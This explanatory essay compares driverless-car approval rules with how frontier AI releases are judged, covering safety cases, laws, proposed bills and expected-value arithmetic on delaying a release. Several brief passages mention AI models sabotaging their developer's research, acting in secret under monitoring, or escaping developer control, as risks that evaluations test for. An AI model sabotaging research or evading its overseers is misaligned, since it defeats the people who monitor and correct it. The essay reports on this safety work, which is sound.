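UN rules, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply, require approval before sale. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the standard is a competent and careful human driver. The regulation also sets minimum following distances, such as about 27 m at 60 km/h, where the RSS formula gives 33 m with the values used above.

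A broader draft UN regulation would cover fully driverless vehicles. Companies would need an audited system for managing safety, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it on for a vote planned for June.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires authorisation. A vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, and a company must take legal responsibility for how it drives. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information. The government must publish safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". It plans to issue permits for small taxi and bus pilot schemes from spring 2026 and to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

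That standard is stricter than being better than the average driver. Waymo's human benchmark includes people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so an 82% reduction doesn't by itself show that its cars match a careful driver. Waymo compares its software in simulation with a model of a sober, attentive driver. It can't make the same comparison with real crash rates, because nobody records how many miles such drivers cover.

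## Deciding whether to release a frontier model

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because both have had enough crashes to compare. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have to decide on a release without such a record for the harms that worry them most, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, because these haven't happened yet. Waymo can also recall its software, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't get the copies back if the release proves to be a mistake.

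### What developers rely on now

Developers start with capability tests, which measure whether a model could do serious harm. In biology, they might ask people with little training to plan how to make a dangerous virus, some with the model's help and some without. If the model makes no difference, the developer can argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. That argument gets harder to make as models improve. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons.

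For a more capable model, the argument depends on safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate filters to catch what it doesn't refuse, watch accounts for misuse and protect the weights from theft. They also test whether the model might cause harm without being asked to, such as by sabotaging the company's research, and they monitor what it does.

A safety case ties this evidence together, as it does for Waymo. Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help anyone to make a pathogen. The argument might have four parts:

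- The model refuses most dangerous requests.
- A filter checks every answer before the user sees it.
- The filter recognises dangerous answers.
- Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the filter.

A formal proof could establish the second part, because ordinary software passes the answers to the filter, and engineers can prove that it never skips this step. The third part needs tests. No filter catches everything, so an attacker can keep trying until a dangerous answer gets through. The fourth part depends on employees as well as software.

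Companies decide whether to release a model using tests and judgement. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk is an unusually detailed published argument about a model already in use. It relies on how the model behaved in tests, its limited ability to act in secret, and monitoring, and it concludes that the risk is very low but not negligible. It contains no formal proof about the model, and nobody could have supplied one, because sabotage has no formal specification and verification tools have trouble even with GPT-2. The proofs closest to frontier models concern the software around them, such as the Cedar rules that Amazon's customers can use to restrict an agent's tools. Those proofs help a customer decide what to let an agent do, but they are little help in judging whether the developer should have released the model.

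The company also writes the argument for releasing its own model. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive says the company's reports run to hundreds of pages but admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees.

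Outside review helps only if the reviewers know what a good safety argument would look like. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, considers a rule that would require a company to halt development whenever outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover thinks nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under such a rule, Westover argues, auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous work would continue "with a stamp of approval".

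People who have worked on these plans share some of that doubt. In a June 2026 podcast with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

Westover also objects that a company could cause harm before release, even if a magic box could identify every dangerous release. For example, it could let someone steal a model it never meant to release. The attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was evaluating its agents, so a proof required at release would have come too late to prevent it. Westover would rather limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or ban them from using any model less than six months old for that research. Such limits don't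 require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe, so they would slow the development of safe and dangerous models alike.

### What the law asks

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until they can judge the remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, to be "acceptable". Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against inputs designed to make a model err. Neither article sets a numerical threshold or requires a proof. A certificate of local robustness could be useful evidence under Article 15, but it would cover only a small part of the risks Article 9 covers, which include those from foreseeable misuse.

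These articles apply to systems used in areas such as hiring or medical devices, so they can cover a product built on a frontier model without covering the model itself. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date they would start to apply to most of these systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

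Developers of frontier models have had separate duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. Most of the leading companies have signed a voluntary code that explains how to do this. A company that signs decides in advance which risks it will accept, allows a safety margin, goes ahead only if the model meets its criteria, and reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. The company therefore still defines acceptable risk, though a regulator can challenge its definition.

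California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law.

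None of these rules requires a frontier developer to get permission before releasing a model. A company that publishes a weak argument for releasing a dangerous model may be fined later, but the model will already be in use.

### Who has to prove what

For now, it is almost always unknown whether a frontier model is safe, so the burden of proof determines whether it is released. Two American proposals from the autumn of 2026 assign that burden in opposite ways.

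Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" (*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

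The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent, so even a perfect proof would not lift it. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a court could decide that some models already on sale fit that description.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, puts the burden on the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out the conditions for blocking a model:

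- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had examined the model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

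Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models in the summer, after hurried phone calls between officials and executives. A court would have demanded evidence and let the company answer it. But the word "imminent" makes the test very hard to meet. If a model could help a competent group build a weapon over the next two years, the risk might be large but not imminent, and the department would probably lose.

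The draft's rules for evaluators are another weakness. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the company they examined, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. The rival FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would license evaluators and let the government stop risky deployments. The earlier draft it was based on defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's summary, *gaaia discussion draft section by section*.

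Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language, and did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answers that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for. Cimino promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

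Suppose careful evaluators can only narrow the chance of a catastrophe from a new model to between 0.1% and 5%. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could release the model because Commerce could not show an imminent risk. Given the same estimate, a department that required convincing evidence of safety before granting a charter would refuse the charter.

| Law or proposal | What someone has to show | If nobody can show it |
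|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk | The state can fine the developer but not block the release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government proves an imminent catastrophic risk to a court | The model stays in use |
| Sanders and Casar, advanced AI | The company meets the new department's rules and gets a charter | The company can't build or sell the model |
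| Sanders and Casar, superintelligence | No evidence is enough | The ban stays |

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported a broader power. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his view that the government should be able to block releases, and even training and internal use, that "present an unacceptable risk to the public". This standard doesn't require the danger to be imminent, though Amodei wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power but still expects people to dispute the judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is so immature.

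### Asking for evidence first

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported developing it. Yoshua Bengio signed the statement. Unlike the Sanders and Casar bill, the statement describes evidence that would end the ban, and it requires scientific agreement, which is a weaker standard than proof.

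Tegmark often compares AI with medicine, where the burden of proof is on the drug company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. The company knows most about the drug, can run the trials and will earn the profits. It also has little reason to look hard for dangers if it can sell the drug without doing so. All of this applies to AI developers too.

The comparison with drugs is weaker when it comes to evidence, because a trial can measure how often patients fall ill but not how often a model causes a catastrophe. Bengio and Tegmark have proposed relying on mathematical guarantees, in the Guaranteed Safe AI programme. But requiring proof that a chatbot is harmless would amount to a ban, since nobody can write a formal specification of harmlessness. People who want proof before release therefore need to name a provable property or admit that they want the model stopped.

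The main argument for waiting is that a catastrophe may be permanent, while a delay is temporary, and this argument doesn't depend on formal methods. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. She compares the worry that a pause would never end to refusing to let someone put you out when you are on fire, in case you can never get warm again. She thinks that if AI is so valuable, nobody will forget to restart it.

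*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to make slowing down possible. Westover warns against waiting to slow down until the danger is obvious, just as a driver heading for a cliff should brake well before the edge in case the brakes work less well than expected.

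### The price of waiting

The best argument against waiting is that it also kills people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation, but for whom refusing it is dangerous too. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives people a longer expected life if

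(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the size of the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would give (1 − x) · 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

Few people who want evidence before a launch want to rule one out forever, so Bostrom's model of timing matters more here. In that model, safety research gradually lowers the risk of a launch while people keep dying of other causes. Suppose that 2.5% of people die each year, which fits an average of 40 years left. If a launch now has a 20% chance of killing everyone and a year's research would halve that, waiting a year is better because it raises each person's chance of reaching the long life from 80% to about 88% (0.90 × 0.975). If the risk is 5% and a year's research would lower it only to 4.5%, waiting is worse because it reduces that chance from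 95% to about 93%.

Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and research progresses slowly. Under many settings of his model, developers should build the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This leaves room for a safety check of a few months, especially during that pause, when developers have a finished system to study. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

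The constant death rate makes short delays look worse than they are. The 170,000 deaths a day come to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year, because so many people are young. At that rate, the second choice above is almost even, at 95% now and 94.8% after a year. The model also counts only people alive today. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and Bostrom acknowledges in an introductory note that a full answer needs other factors. Including future generations would make extinction much worse and so favour longer delays.

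Some readers reject the conclusion outright. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper in *full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. At 58, he fears dying in an AI catastrophe before he turns 65.

A pause might also be hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a rush of investment, that investors are easily frightened, and that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter" in which money and interest disappear. This answers Grace's assumption that people would simply start again. The argument is more convincing for a long general pause than for one company's three-month check, which investors would probably tolerate.

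Developers also have to consider rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that halting AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down, though, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also thinks that stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, but is more sympathetic to choosing a speed that institutions can cope with.

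Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train their models partly on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods. A short delay would therefore do less harm than the gap between the two countries suggests. This argument is weaker if a Chinese company can make the next advance alone. Lifland also thinks making the risk very low would take many years and an agreement with China.

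### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided it needed better alignment and model-weight security before training a more capable system. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

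The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small mainly because research continues during the delay. A training run that starts six weeks late can use six more weeks of improvements, so the resulting model may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

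Amodei and Lifland are measuring different effects of a delay. Six weeks can be expensive for a company competing for customers but barely change when the world gets a dangerous model. The estimate of 2 to 3 days also leaves out the value of the work Anthropic wanted the time for. If Anthropic fixes a weakness that would have let someone steal the weights, the delay will have been worth much more than that estimate.

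Lifland expects a second measure to have more effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei wants in law, he estimates delays of about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. A short wait that applies to every model has more effect than a longer one that happens once, because each model helps to build the next.

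### When a proof is worth three months

A calculation with invented numbers shows what a developer must believe to justify delaying a release for a proof. Suppose a finished model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, which would do as much harm as 1,000 months of using the model would do good. The proof takes three months and covers a share s of the disaster risk, and its assumptions have a 90% chance of holding in practice.

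1. Without the proof, the expected loss is 1% of 1,000 months, or 10 months.
2. The proof saves 10 × 0.9 × s, or 9s months.
3. Waiting costs 3 months, so it pays if s is more than one third.

If the proof covers 40% of the risk, it saves 3.6 months' worth of benefits, and the developer should wait. If it covers 30%, it saves only 2.7 months' worth, and the developer should release the model now.

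The saving comes from cases where an attempted proof fails and reveals a fault, and the developer then fixes the fault or withholds the model. A successful proof doesn't by itself make a model safer, because the model already met its specification. The calculation assumes that the developer can attempt the proof and respond to any fault within the three months.

The result also depends on the 1%, which nobody can measure.

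| Disaster risk | Share the proof has to cover |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 0.3% | More than 100%, so waiting never pays |

People who disagree about delaying a release often disagree about the risk in the first column. Someone who believes it is 5% should wait even for a narrow proof, while someone who believes it is 0.3% shouldn't wait even for a complete one, so learning more about formal methods would not settle their disagreement.

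Realistic proofs may remove well under a third of the risk of disaster. A proof that every answer goes through the filter, for example, prevents only disasters in which the software skips the filter. But such a proof may not require a three-month delay. The software around a model changes less than the model does, so engineers can often verify it during training. If the proof is ready when the model is, it doesn't delay the release, and even a small reduction in risk is worth having.

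A developer can also lose less by waiting if it gives the model to a few vetted users first, much as aviation regulators limit a system's authority to what the evidence supports. If those users get half the benefits of a full release during the three months, the delay loses 1.5 months of benefits instead of 3, and a proof that covers 30% of the risk becomes worth waiting for. This assumes that the limited release adds little risk.

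The calculation treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 months as equal to a certain loss of 10 months. That is reasonable for losses a society can recover from, and RAND compared early and late driverless cars in roughly this way. It is much harder to defend when the loss is permanent. A thousand months is only 83 years, and the loss might be many times greater if the disaster could end human civilisation. A developer that waits three months can still release the model, but it may never get to reconsider a release.

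Waiting also gives people time to learn things unrelated to the proof. With s at 0.3, about 7 months' worth of expected loss lies outside the proof's coverage. If ordinary testing during the three months found and fixed problems accounting for just a twentieth of that loss, it would save another 0.35 months, bringing the total to 3.05 months, enough to justify the delay.

Competitors affect both what the proof saves and what the public loses by waiting for it. Suppose a competitor will release a similar model next week regardless, and half of the 1% risk comes from that model. With s at 0.4, the proof saves 1.8 months instead of 3.6. But the public can use the competitor's model during the delay, so it loses less than three months of benefits. The developer weighs the delay differently, because it loses those customers even if the public loses little.

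The developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't bear most of the loss if something goes wrong. If it would suffer only a tenth of the damage from a disaster but lose all of the income from a delay, a proof that saves the public 3.6 months is worth only 0.36 months to the company, which will release the model without waiting for it. This is a strong reason not to leave the decision to the developer alone. Delay also harms people, such as patients whose treatment depends on research the model would have sped up, and the developer's accounts don't include that harm either.

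A narrow proof can also make people careless. With s at 0.4, the proof leaves a risk of 0.64%, and the developer comes out ahead by 0.6 months. Suppose the developer then advertises the model as "formally verified", customers give it more access, and the safety team monitors it less closely. If that raises the risk to 0.71%, the expected loss grows by 0.7 months, which is more than the 0.6 months gained, and everyone would have been better off without the proof.
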